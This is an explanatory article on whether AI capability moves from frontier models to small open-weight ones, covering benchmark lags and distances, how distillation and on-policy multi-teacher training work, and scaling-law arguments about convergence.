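# Do AI capability gains stay in the largest models or spread to small ones? Distillation, the frontier and safety testing

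## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, code and other output one small piece at a time. A handful of companies build the most capable ones and run them in data centres. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date, whether or not the public can use it. There are also many smaller, less capable models, some of which run on a home computer.

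A small model can come close to the frontier. In April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 shared the lead on the Intelligence Index, a combined test score from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Both had 57 points, according to *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company then moved the index toward longer and harder tasks, and in June it gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 46 points on the new version (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A further revision in early August moved most scores by less than a point. That month the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop. It scored 52, as the software developer Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. This put it ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, one of the spring's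 two leaders, but the frontier had also advanced, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in first place in August at 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Do gains in AI capability stay in the largest models or spread to small ones? The answer depends partly on whether progress at the frontier is slowing while small models keep improving. It also depends on distillation, the training of one model, the student, on the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher. If small models improve mainly by learning from frontier models, their progress depends on the frontier's. The answer matters for who holds the strongest capabilities and for safety testing, since testing a few large models protects less if many small ones can soon do the same things.

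### How developers build and test a model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Developers often put the parameter count in a model's name, as in Qwen3.8 27B, which has 27 billion. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and these are called the active parameters. Alibaba's larger Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active, according to the article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The total count determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count determines most of the arithmetic per token and therefore much of the cost of running the model.

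A small model is one that can run on a single consumer graphics card, which limits it to roughly 40 billion parameters because of the card's memory. At the common precision of 16 bits per parameter, 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes, but a top gaming card such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090 holds only 32. (The research institute Epoch AI uses that card, at under $2,500, as its example of consumer hardware.) Users make larger models fit by rounding the parameters to fewer bits. The copy that Willison (2026) tried in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* took up 17 gigabytes, or about five bits per parameter. At that rate, 40 billion parameters need 25 gigabytes, which leaves some memory free for running the model.

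Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token of training text. A 27-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens would then need about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training it on 40 trillion tokens would take four times as much compute, the same as training a model four times the size on the original text, so even a small model can take a great deal of compute to train.

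Compute efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. A well-known example is V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes V3 as the best open pretrained model of its time, built with a tenth of the compute used for its nearest open rival, Meta's Llama 3.

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters after each batch to reduce the errors. This stage gives the model most of its knowledge of language and the world. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate example answers from people or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. For Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba used coding and office tasks,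 some of them several days' worth of work. A reward system ran the model's code, judged text and images against a list of criteria, and used AI agents to inspect results.

Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Traces can improve answers, but they take time. When Willison asked Qwen3.8 27B to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the model took 21 minutes to write 22,276 tokens of reasoning and 3,223 tokens of drawing.

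A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and an index combines several benchmarks into one number. Version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index averages nine benchmarks. Knowledge work, coding, science and a general category that includes factual recall each get a quarter of the weight. Artificial Analysis warns that the index does not suit every use and consists mainly of English text. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) objected to the weights because agentic work and short coding problems made up 58% of the index in July. The analyst treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness, not general capability.

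Two models with the same average score can also differ widely on individual tests, so a claim that they are equal has to name the test. Qwen3.5 27B, a predecessor of the August model, scored 42 in April 2026, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 at its medium reasoning setting. The small model was ahead by 55 to 46 on agentic tasks, where a model takes many steps with tools, but far behind, at −42 against −10, on a test of factual knowledge that penalises made-up answers. Artificial Analysis attributes that weakness to the model's size, since more parameters improve recall. Qwen, Alibaba's research lab, published similarly uneven comparisons for Qwen3.8 27B. The model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on one test of software engineering (61.7 against 53.4) and lost on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions (30.8 against 40.0).

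An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's app or paid interface, so the developer can monitor their use and withdraw the model. Open-weight models may still come with licence conditions. Qwen3.8 27B has a standard permissive licence, but Alibaba requires the largest commercial users of Qwen3.8-Max to give attribution or, in some cases, negotiate a separate licence.

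### Four meanings of "diffusing downward"

People who write that AI capability is diffusing downward may mean that it is moving to models with fewer parameters, to lower prices, to downloadable weights, or to companies with less compute. These changes have different consequences. When a capability needs fewer parameters, it can run on ordinary hardware. A lower price lets more people use it, but the seller can still refuse a customer. Once the weights can be downloaded, the developer can no longer control who uses the model, though running a very large one still requires a data centre or a hosting company. And when companies with less compute can build strong models, more organisations decide how such models behave.

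A model can count as diffusion in one of these senses but not in another. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had the same index score as Qwen3.8 27B in August. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Luna's cost at $0.21 per index task, against $2.75 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Luna is an example of diffusion only to a lower price, because OpenAI has not released its weights or disclosed its size. DeepSeek V4 Pro is downloadable and cost only $0.04 per task in June, when GPT-5.5 cost $0.99, but at 1.7 trillion parameters it is far from small. Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, is larger still.

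A small model can still be expensive to use. Hosting companies charge more for Qwen3.8 27B than for most open models of its size, and its long reasoning traces raise the cost further. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* puts the cost at $3.53 per task on a later, harder version of the index. In November 2026 the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which has almost the same number of parameters and the same score. It costs about a sixth as much to use, according to Xataka's *Hay un modelo de IA local que está causando furor*, and has a fifth as many active parameters.

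| Model | Small? | Cheap to use? | Open-weight? | From a company with less compute than the US leaders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | Undisclosed | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | No, 1.7 trillion parameters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | No, 2.8 trillion parameters | In between, $0.94 per task in July | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B (Alibaba) | Yes | No, expensive for its size | Yes | Yes |

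The last column needs careful reading. Google's Gemma 4 31B is small and open-weight, but Google has more compute than almost any other company, so the model is not evidence that a company with less compute could have built it. Similarly, a low training cost for one model does not show how much compute its developer used on earlier experiments.

### Lag and distance

There are two ways to measure how far a class of models is behind the frontier. The lag is the time since the frontier first reached the level these models have now. The distance is the difference in capability, in points, between the best of these models and the frontier on a given day. The lag and the distance can move in opposite directions.

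As an invented example, suppose that the frontier stands at 100 points on some scale and gains 10 points in the first year, 20 in the second and 40 in the third. Suppose also that the best small model always matches the frontier of one year earlier.

| End of year | Frontier | Best small model | Lag | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 100 | 12 months | 10 points |
| 2 | 130 | 110 | 12 months | 20 points |
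| 3 | 170 | 130 | 12 months | 40 points |

Small models can accurately be described as keeping up, judging by the lag, or as falling further behind each year, judging by the distance. The distance is what the frontier has gained during the lag, so it grows whenever the frontier speeds up and the lag does not shrink enough to compensate. The distance could grow even while the lag fell. If small models in the third year were only nine months behind, and the frontier gained its 40 points evenly over that year, the distance would be 30 points, still more than the year before.

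Which measure to use depends on the purpose. A government needs the lag if it wants to know how long it has between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its arrival on home computers. A company needs the distance if it wants to know how much better its best model is than a free one. Anyone who hopes that defenders with frontier models can outmatch attackers with small ones also needs the distance.

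Distance depends on the scale. Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 in August and scores 20 on version 5.0.2 of the same index, although the model did not change. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs, warns that scores from different versions may reflect new tests as well as new models. If the scale has a ceiling, the distance also has to shrink as the best models approach 100%, whatever happens to their real abilities. Stretching or squeezing a scale does not change the lag, as long as the models stay in the same order. The lag can still differ between tests, because a model may catch up in coding long before it catches up in factual knowledge.

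The lag is hard to measure exactly because companies release models in steps. Suppose a small model scores 112 points today, and frontier models reached 110 points fourteen months ago and 118 points ten months ago. The small model's lag is then between ten and fourteen months. An analyst can report that range, or draw a smooth curve through each group of models and measure the time between them. scaling01 does both, and also separates this backward-looking lag from a forward-looking one, the time until the follower reaches today's frontier. The forward-looking lag is uncertain because it is a forecast.

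### Four possible worlds

There are four possible combinations, depending on whether the frontier is slowing and whether small models are improving, and they imply different predictions for the lag and the distance.

| | Small models keep rising | Small models stall |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier keeps its pace | Lag steady or shrinking; distance can persist or grow | Lag and distance both grow |
| Frontier slows | Distance shrinks toward zero | Distance levels off; lag still grows |

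If frontier models keep improving at their current pace and small models keep improving behind them, each new capability would reach ordinary hardware after a delay. The leading companies would have stronger models by then, but they would no longer be the only ones with that capability. Safety testers would have a limited period in which only a few organisations have a given capability.

If frontier models kept improving at their current pace while small models stalled, that would suggest some abilities require a minimum model size. The strongest capabilities would then stay with those who can afford to run large models, and testing those models would cover most of the risk.

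If instead the frontier slows and small models keep improving, the leaders' advantage shrinks. People usually imagine this when they hear that small models are catching up. The distance would shrink even if the lag stayed at twelve months, because the frontier would gain less in each twelve months. Whether small models could overtake the leaders would depend largely on why they were improving. A student that relies on its teacher's outputs may come close to a teacher that has stopped improving, but it is less likely to overtake that teacher than a model with its own better data or methods would be.

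In the remaining world, both stall and the ranking freezes. The lag still grows by a month every month because time passes, while the distance stays the same, so a growing lag alone cannot show that the frontier is pulling away.

These worlds are harder to tell apart when companies do not release their best models. In June 2026 the model with the highest index score, Claude Fable 5, was unavailable to users. A month later, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models, partly because of legal uncertainty over capabilities in hacking and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If so, public scores could show a slowing frontier and a shrinking distance even while the companies' unreleased models improved as fast as before.

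## How distillation trains a small model on a large one

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In pretraining, the target is the token that actually comes next in the text, and every other token counts as equally wrong. Distillation in its original form replaces that target with the teacher's probabilities. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and standard formula. The three Google researchers wanted to compress models too cumbersome for everyday use into small ones that could serve many users quickly. They credited Rich Caruana and collaborators with an earlier version, in which the student copied the teacher's raw scores.

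### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

The developer first runs the teacher on a training example and records its scores, v₁, v₂ and so on, one for each token. The softmax gives token i the probability

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. Models are normally at a temperature of 1 in training. A higher temperature moves the probabilities closer together but keeps their order. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A is the correct one, and the teacher's scores are 4, 2 and 0. The possible targets, rounded to two places, are then as follows.

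| Target for the student | Token A (score 4) | Token B (score 2) | Token C (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct token only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher, temperature 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Teacher, temperature 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The student processes the same example, and the softmax turns its scores into probabilities qᵢ at the same temperature. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the loss

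L = (1 − w) · T² · [−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ] + w · [−log rₖ]

The first bracket is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second is the ordinary training loss, where rₖ is the student's probability for the correct token k at temperature 1. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a small weight w on the second bracket. Raising the temperature shrinks the first bracket's effect on the parameters roughly in proportion to 1/T², so the factor T² is included to keep the balance between the two brackets roughly constant. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

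The teacher's probabilities for wrong answers give the student information that the correct answer alone does not. Suppose an untrained student gives each of the three tokens a probability of one third. If the target is simply token A, training lowers the scores of B and C equally. If the target is the teacher's probabilities at temperature 2, the student's one third is too high by 0.09 for B and by 0.24 for C, so training lowers C's score almost three times as strongly as B's. From one example the student learns that B is a plausible alternative and C is not. Hinton and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a BMW. A good model will rarely mistake it for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

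The researchers tested how much a student can learn from these small probabilities by training one to recognise handwritten digits without showing it any 3s. It could learn about 3s only from the probability that the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits. The student still recognised 87% of the 1,010 threes in the test. This rose to 98.6% after the researchers increased its general tendency to answer "3", by an amount they tuned on the same test.

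The best temperature depended on the student's size. With 300 or more units in each of its two layers, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better. A high temperature trains the student to match the teacher's scores even for very unlikely answers, and a very small student seems to do better without matching those scores.

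A language model repeats the comparison at every position in a text. DeepSeek's V4 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so using one as the teacher gives about 128,000 probabilities at each position, while ordinary text gives only one correct token. Developers often keep only the few dozen highest probabilities to save memory.

This form of distillation requires the teacher's scores and, in the simplest case, a student with the same vocabulary. The company that built the teacher can get the scores, and so can anyone who downloads an open-weight model, but customers of a closed model generally see only text. Google used a large teacher this way in the later training of its Gemma 3 models, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects,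 reproduces a statement in which Anthropic said that frontier companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones.

Later variants of distillation changed where the training text comes from and what the teacher must supply. Some are used during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that adds specialised material such as code or worked reasoning.

| Variant | Who writes the text | Access to the teacher | Usual place in training |
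|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | People or the teacher | Probabilities | Pretraining or fine-tuning |
| Training on answers | The teacher | Text | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Training on reasoning traces | The teacher | Text, including the traces | Mid-training and supervised fine-tuning |
| On-policy distillation | The student | Probabilities for the student's text | After supervised fine-tuning |
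| Merging specialists | The student | Probabilities from every specialist | After the specialists' reinforcement learning |
| Self-distillation | The student | The developer's own model | Late in training, often as a repair |

### Training on the teacher's text

The least demanding form of distillation uses only the teacher's text output. The developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, discards poor answers and trains the student to predict the rest token by token. This is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by a model instead of by people. Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush called it sequence-level knowledge distillation in 2016.

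Text shows the teacher's probabilities only indirectly. If the teacher in the example above answers once at temperature 1, the student gets a single token, most likely A. Over thousands of answers, A, B and C appear about 87%, 12% and 2% of the time. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* points out that, on average, training on sampled text therefore has the same objective as training on the probabilities. But a long answer is unlikely to occur twice, so in practice the student gets one choice at each point and learns little about the alternatives.

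A final answer also shows little of how the teacher reached it, so reasoning traces are very useful. DeepSeek used plain fine-tuning to train much smaller Qwen and Llama models on traces from its reasoning model R1. Students trained this way imitate the intermediate steps as well as the conclusion. The datasets are large. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter student on 400,000 prompts with responses from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model four times its size. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026), puts fine-tuning sets at around a million prompts and says that good prompts are now often harder to get than good answers.

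Anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model can see its reasoning traces, but many closed models hide theirs. Google's Gemini used to display its traces but quickly stopped, probably because Google feared distillation, according to Interconnects. Hiding traces hinders distillation because, according to Lambert, answers without them are very hard to train on.

A student model usually trains on a teacher's text before reinforcement learning. The text gives the student a first version of a skill, which reinforcement learning then improves. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes such data as an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, especially early in mid-training. The Chinese company Xiaomi followed this order with MiMo-V2-Flash. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), synthetic reasoning data made up about 5% of a 4-trillion-token mid-training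 stage, or some 200 billion tokens.

### On-policy distillation

A student trained only on its teacher's answers gets no training on text that contains its own mistakes. Each token it writes depends on the tokens before it, so one slip can lead to a situation that no training example covered, where further slips are more likely. If the chance of such a slip is 1% at each token, the student will write 100 tokens without one only 37% of the time, and will almost never write 1,000 without one. Reasoning traces often run to many thousands of tokens.

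Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, adapted a remedy from robotics, where a learner acts, an expert marks what it should have done, and the learner trains on the corrections. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model in training. A common version has four steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes that answer in a single pass and computes the probability it would have given to each token. It does not write anything itself.
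3. For each token, the training program takes the logarithm of the teacher's probability and subtracts the logarithm of the student's.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes tokens with a positive result more likely and tokens with a negative result less likely.

Suppose the student gives token C a probability of 0.50 and writes it, while the teacher gives it 0.016. The result is log(0.016 / 0.50), or about −3.4, which pushes the student strongly away from C. If the student had instead written A, which it gives 0.30 and the teacher gives 0.87, the result would have been about +1.1.

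Averaged over the student's choices, these steps reduce a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(student ‖ teacher) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The divergence between the teacher's and student's token probabilities is zero when the two models agree. The original distillation method reduces the forward divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. This weights each token by the teacher's probability, whereas the reverse divergence weights it by the student's.

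To weight whole answers by how likely the student is to write them, the developer has to train on answers that the student writes. Training on these answers protects against compounding errors. If the student makes a mistake early in an answer, the rest of the answer continues from it, and the student learns from the teacher's probabilities how to continue from there. The student therefore gets corrections in the situations it will meet. This protection doesn't depend on the direction of the divergence. Agarwal and colleagues also used the forward divergence on student-written text and beat the methods that rely on fixed text.

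The direction of the divergence does matter when a student is too small to reproduce everything its teacher can do. The forward divergence penalises the student for giving too little probability to anything the teacher might write, so the student may spread its probability thinly and write things the teacher never would. The reverse divergence lets it concentrate on a few good options and drop the rest, which makes its answers less varied. In the experiments reported in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), students trained with the reverse divergence were more accurate at first but a worse starting point for later reinforcement learning.

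Thinking Machines compares the main training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only whether you won. Training on the teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of your own moves. In one of the company's examples, a 4-billion-parameter student treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The 235-billion-parameter teacher assigned low probabilities to the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning, but it did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that followed predictably from the text before it. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have given the whole attempt a single low score.

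These grades take little compute, since the smaller model writes the text and the larger one needs only a single pass over it. But the student must already be competent, because the teacher grades only the tokens the student writes. Agarwal and colleagues therefore started from fine-tuned students, and Thinking Machines first trained its student on the 400,000 prompts with written answers. For the same reason, the method suits skills better than facts the student lacks, as *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) found.

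On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for each token of text the student generated. Anyone can get these from an open-weight model, but not from an interface that returns only text. A closed model can still grade the student's output, but that amounts to reinforcement learning with an AI judge, and the student no longer gets a signal for every token.

### When the student is as large as the teacher

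In 2026 many developers adopted on-policy distillation mainly to combine skills from different fields in one model, rather than to make models smaller. Reinforcement learning in several fields at once tends to improve some skills at the expense of others. Training in one field after another also causes losses, because later stages weaken the skills learned in earlier ones. Xiaomi addressed this in MiMo-V2-Flash with multi-teacher on-policy distillation, or MOPD. The developer fine-tunes a model, makes several copies and trains each copy with reinforcement learning in one field, such as mathematics, coding or web search. The original fine-tuned model then becomes the student. It answers prompts from all the fields, and the specialist in the relevant field scores each token of its answer.

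DeepSeek built V4 in this way, with more than ten specialists. As *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains, the method entirely replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning in the company's earlier recipe. The loss is a weighted sum of reverse divergences, one for each specialist:

L = Σⱼ wⱼ · D(student ‖ specialistⱼ)

where the weight wⱼ reflects the importance of specialist j. DeepSeek compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary because, in its experience, a comparison of only the token the student wrote gives a noisy signal and often makes training unstable. Storing all those probabilities would take too much memory, so the system saves each teacher's last internal state and recomputes the scores from it when needed.

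Comparing the two models on only the token the student wrote takes less compute and may be enough in some cases. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) merged three specialists into a 30-billion-parameter student and got slightly better overall results this way than by using the teacher's 64 most likely tokens. It is also unclear whether the student needs to write the training text at all when a developer merges specialists. Ma and colleagues found that training on the student's own text worked better than fine-tuning on the specialists' answers, but *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned training on fixed teacher data did just as well.

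The practice has still spread quickly. *MOPD-Router* (2026) also lists GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models whose developers use it. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each. The twelve did not fit on the training chips together, so the system loaded one at a time, as prompts required. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) treats training specialists and then merging them as the characteristic recipe of 2026.

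As Hugging Face observes, the teachers in these pipelines are usually the same size as the student, and they are better only in their own field. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a larger outside model of 235 billion parameters, the student got worse at mathematics. The outside model's probabilities were much further from the student's at the start, with a divergence of about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the specialist.

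Merging specialists therefore does not move capability from large models to small ones. The new skill comes from the specialists' reinforcement learning, and V4 Pro has more than a trillion parameters before and after the merger. But the same pipeline can include the older kind of distillation at an earlier stage. Before Ma and colleagues trained any specialists, they fine-tuned their starting model partly on answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model about four times the size of theirs.

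A model can also be its own teacher. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, trained its Composer 2.5 model by adding a hint about the desired behaviour to the prompt. The same model, π, acted as the teacher with the hint and as the student without it. Training brings the student's probabilities, π(token | text), closer to the teacher's, π(token | text, hint), until the model behaves as desired without the hint.

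Other developers use an earlier version of the model as the teacher, which doesn't require access to anyone else's model. Thinking Machines fine-tuned a model on internal company documents, which made it worse at following instructions. Distilling from the version before fine-tuning restored this ability, and the model kept its new knowledge. GLM-5's developers used an earlier version to recover abilities that had faded during successive rounds of reinforcement learning.

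### Distillation or synthetic data

Public arguments about distillation mostly concern text that one company's model generated and another company used for training. Many researchers would call that text synthetic data. According to Interconnects, this differs from the 2015 method of distillation, which trains a student to match the teacher's probability distribution, because the paid interfaces of closed models do not expose the information needed to do that.

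The word "distillation" also suggests a flow from strong models to weak ones that, in practice, may not be there. Developers use model-written text for much more than copying a stronger model's answers. They produce much of it by using a model to process and refine data they already have. Lambert explains in *Lecture 7* that such text replaced human writing in the later stages of training because it was cheaper and faster to produce, though only once models of about GPT-4's level could write it reliably. He also says that open research projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller and unexpected one.

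But the broad use of "distillation" is as old as the narrow one. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis from the same year as Hinton and colleagues' paper, credits them with the term but applies it to any transfer from a cumbersome model to a convenient one. Kim and Rush extended the term to training on text a year later. There is some mathematical support for this, since training on sampled text has the same objective, on average, as distillation in the narrow sense. Even Interconnects accepts that synthetic data from a model you do not own is "all arguably distillation".

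How much small models appear to owe to distillation depends largely on the definition. Under the narrow definition, outsiders with text-only access to a closed frontier model cannot distil it, however much of its text they train on. Under the broad one, nearly every current model is partly distilled, including frontier models trained on text from their developers' earlier systems.

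## Theoretical arguments for convergence and for a lasting lead

A developer can gain on the frontier without copying anyone's outputs. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so the same budget buys a better model every year. The leaders benefit from this too, and they spend more every year. MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the gap will still eventually close. They call a model "meek" if the people who train or run it have a limited budget. Their main argument is about developers with less compute, and a second version is about running models on a small budget. Neither is specifically about small or open-weight models.

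### A fixed training budget against a growing one

In pretraining, a model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) falls as training compute rises, but more and more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues use the formula

L(C) = A · C^(−α) + L₀, with A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7

where C is the training compute in FLOP and the loss is in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute can lower, because human text is partly unpredictable. Only the first term can shrink, and halving it takes almost 90 times as much compute.

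In the model, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times as much effective compute each year. The leader gets the same improvements and also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. If both start with compute C₀, the gap in loss after t years is

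gap(t) = A · (3.92^t · C₀)^(−α) − A · (14^t · C₀)^(−α)

The gap starts at zero, grows while the leader pulls ahead, and shrinks once both are close to the floor. It peaks at

t = ln[ln(g_h · g_a · g_i) / ln(g_h · g_a)] / (α · ln g_i)

where g_h, g_a and g_i are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and investment. With the rates above, this is about 3.3 years. In the researchers' example both developers start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP.

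| Year | Leader's budget | Loss above the floor, fixed budget | Loss above the floor, leader | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
| 10 | $338 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 20 | $114 trillion | 0.012 | below 0.001 | 0.012 |

No company could afford the spending in the last row, but the result does not depend on it. If the leader stopped raising its budget after year five, the gap at year ten would be about 0.06 instead of 0.09.

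Year 0 is when the fixed budget was enough to train a frontier model, which was 2017 for a budget of $1,000. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, so the leaders' advantage over developers with a budget in that range should have peaked in the early to mid-2020s. The timing is sensitive to α. With an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes after nine or ten years. In *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, Murray quotes Lynch calling scale "a short-term strategy" and puts the peak at roughly five years, which does not match the paper's own rates.

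A gap of 0.09 nats is also larger than it sounds. It means the leader's model typically gives the correct next token 9% more probability, compared with 22% more at the peak. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model is better, with a 5% chance of error. By their formula, the observer would need 13 tokens at the peak and only 30 at year ten.

The lag grows by almost six months every year. After ten years, the fixed-budget developer has the effective compute that the leader had after 5.2 years, which puts it 4.8 years behind. If measured lags are steady or shrinking, the followers must be benefiting from something this model leaves out, such as growing budgets of their own or distillation.

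The follower's progress in the model comes almost entirely from algorithms. Over ten years, cheaper hardware gives it 29 times as many operations for its $1,000, while better algorithms make each operation nearly 30,000 times as effective. This assumes that algorithms help small training runs as much as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, tested that assumption by removing well-known innovations from small language models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. The team could account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency in small training runs, against an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023. Most of the difference seems to come from innovations that help more as compute grows, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A decade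 of better algorithms may have made training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP only 20 times as efficient.

If the follower got only that factor of 20 per decade while the leader kept the full 2.8 a year, the gap would peak at 0.41 nats after 4.6 years and still be 0.30 nats at year ten. This is an extreme case, since $1,000 buys far more than 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters. The gap would still close eventually, but the leader would have a large advantage for much longer.

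### A fixed price per token

Most people pay to use models and never train one. In their second version, Gundlach and colleagues consider a user who can spend one cent per million tokens. Running costs depend mainly on model size, so they use the slowest of several estimates of falling prices to infer that the effective size of the model this user can run grows ninefold each year. Developers normally increase the training text in step with the parameters, so a model nine times as large takes 81 times as much compute to train. Algorithmic progress multiplies this by 2.8, so the effective training compute behind the user's model grows about 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the leader's.

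The user's gap is then

gap(t) = max(loss of the user's model − loss of the leader's model, 0)

(The paper prints the subtraction in reverse, which would make the gap zero throughout.) A user who could at first afford only a model with a thousandth of the leader's training compute would catch up in about two and a half years. The gap then stays at zero, because nobody can run a better model than the best one that exists.

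This convergence is much faster because someone else has already paid for the training. The ninefold yearly gain also includes the effect of distillation, which the researchers list as one way to get a large model's performance from fewer parameters. The result therefore shows how quickly frontier capability could reach customers, but not that a developer with little compute could have produced it.

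The researchers compared both versions with data from Artificial Analysis, as of spring 2025. They measured the gap in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, between the best model overall and the best one priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. This gap closed quickly, as the fixed-price version predicts, but it had been widest in 2023 and 2024, which does not fit the training version. When they held parameter count fixed instead, the gap looked constant or growing, though they call this part of the data inconclusive. They had parameter counts only for open-weight models and used them as a stand-in for training compute. That works badly for small models trained on unusually large amounts of text or on a teacher's outputs.

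They also point out that a growing gap would not contradict their theory. Models with 7 billion parameters were at the frontier in about 2023, so they expect the gap to keep growing until about 2027. Until then, the check cannot be used to distinguish a temporary gap from a permanent one. It supports convergence for cheap models but does not show whether small ones will also converge.

### Long tasks and training beyond human text

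Gundlach and colleagues attribute convergence to the fixed target of pretraining, which is to predict human text. That task requires a limited number of abilities, and models pick up rarer ones as they grow. The researchers say they are uncertain whether their result holds when reinforcement learning or synthetic data takes a model beyond that target.

Reinforcement learning has diminishing returns of its own. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a model's success rate to an S-shaped curve, plotted against the logarithm of compute, with a ceiling at the top. If the tasks stay the same, followers should eventually approach that ceiling as well. However, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that the curve flattens only after very long training, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) puts the plateau far beyond most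 runs with limited compute. Until then, a simpler formula describes the success rate R well:

R(C) = R₀ + B · log(C / C_ref)

Here B is the slope and C_ref is a reference amount of compute. Every doubling of compute adds the same amount to R. If the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's grows 3.57-fold a year, the gap in R therefore widens by B · log 3.57 each year until the leader nears the ceiling. By then the leader may have moved on to harder tasks, which have a new curve.

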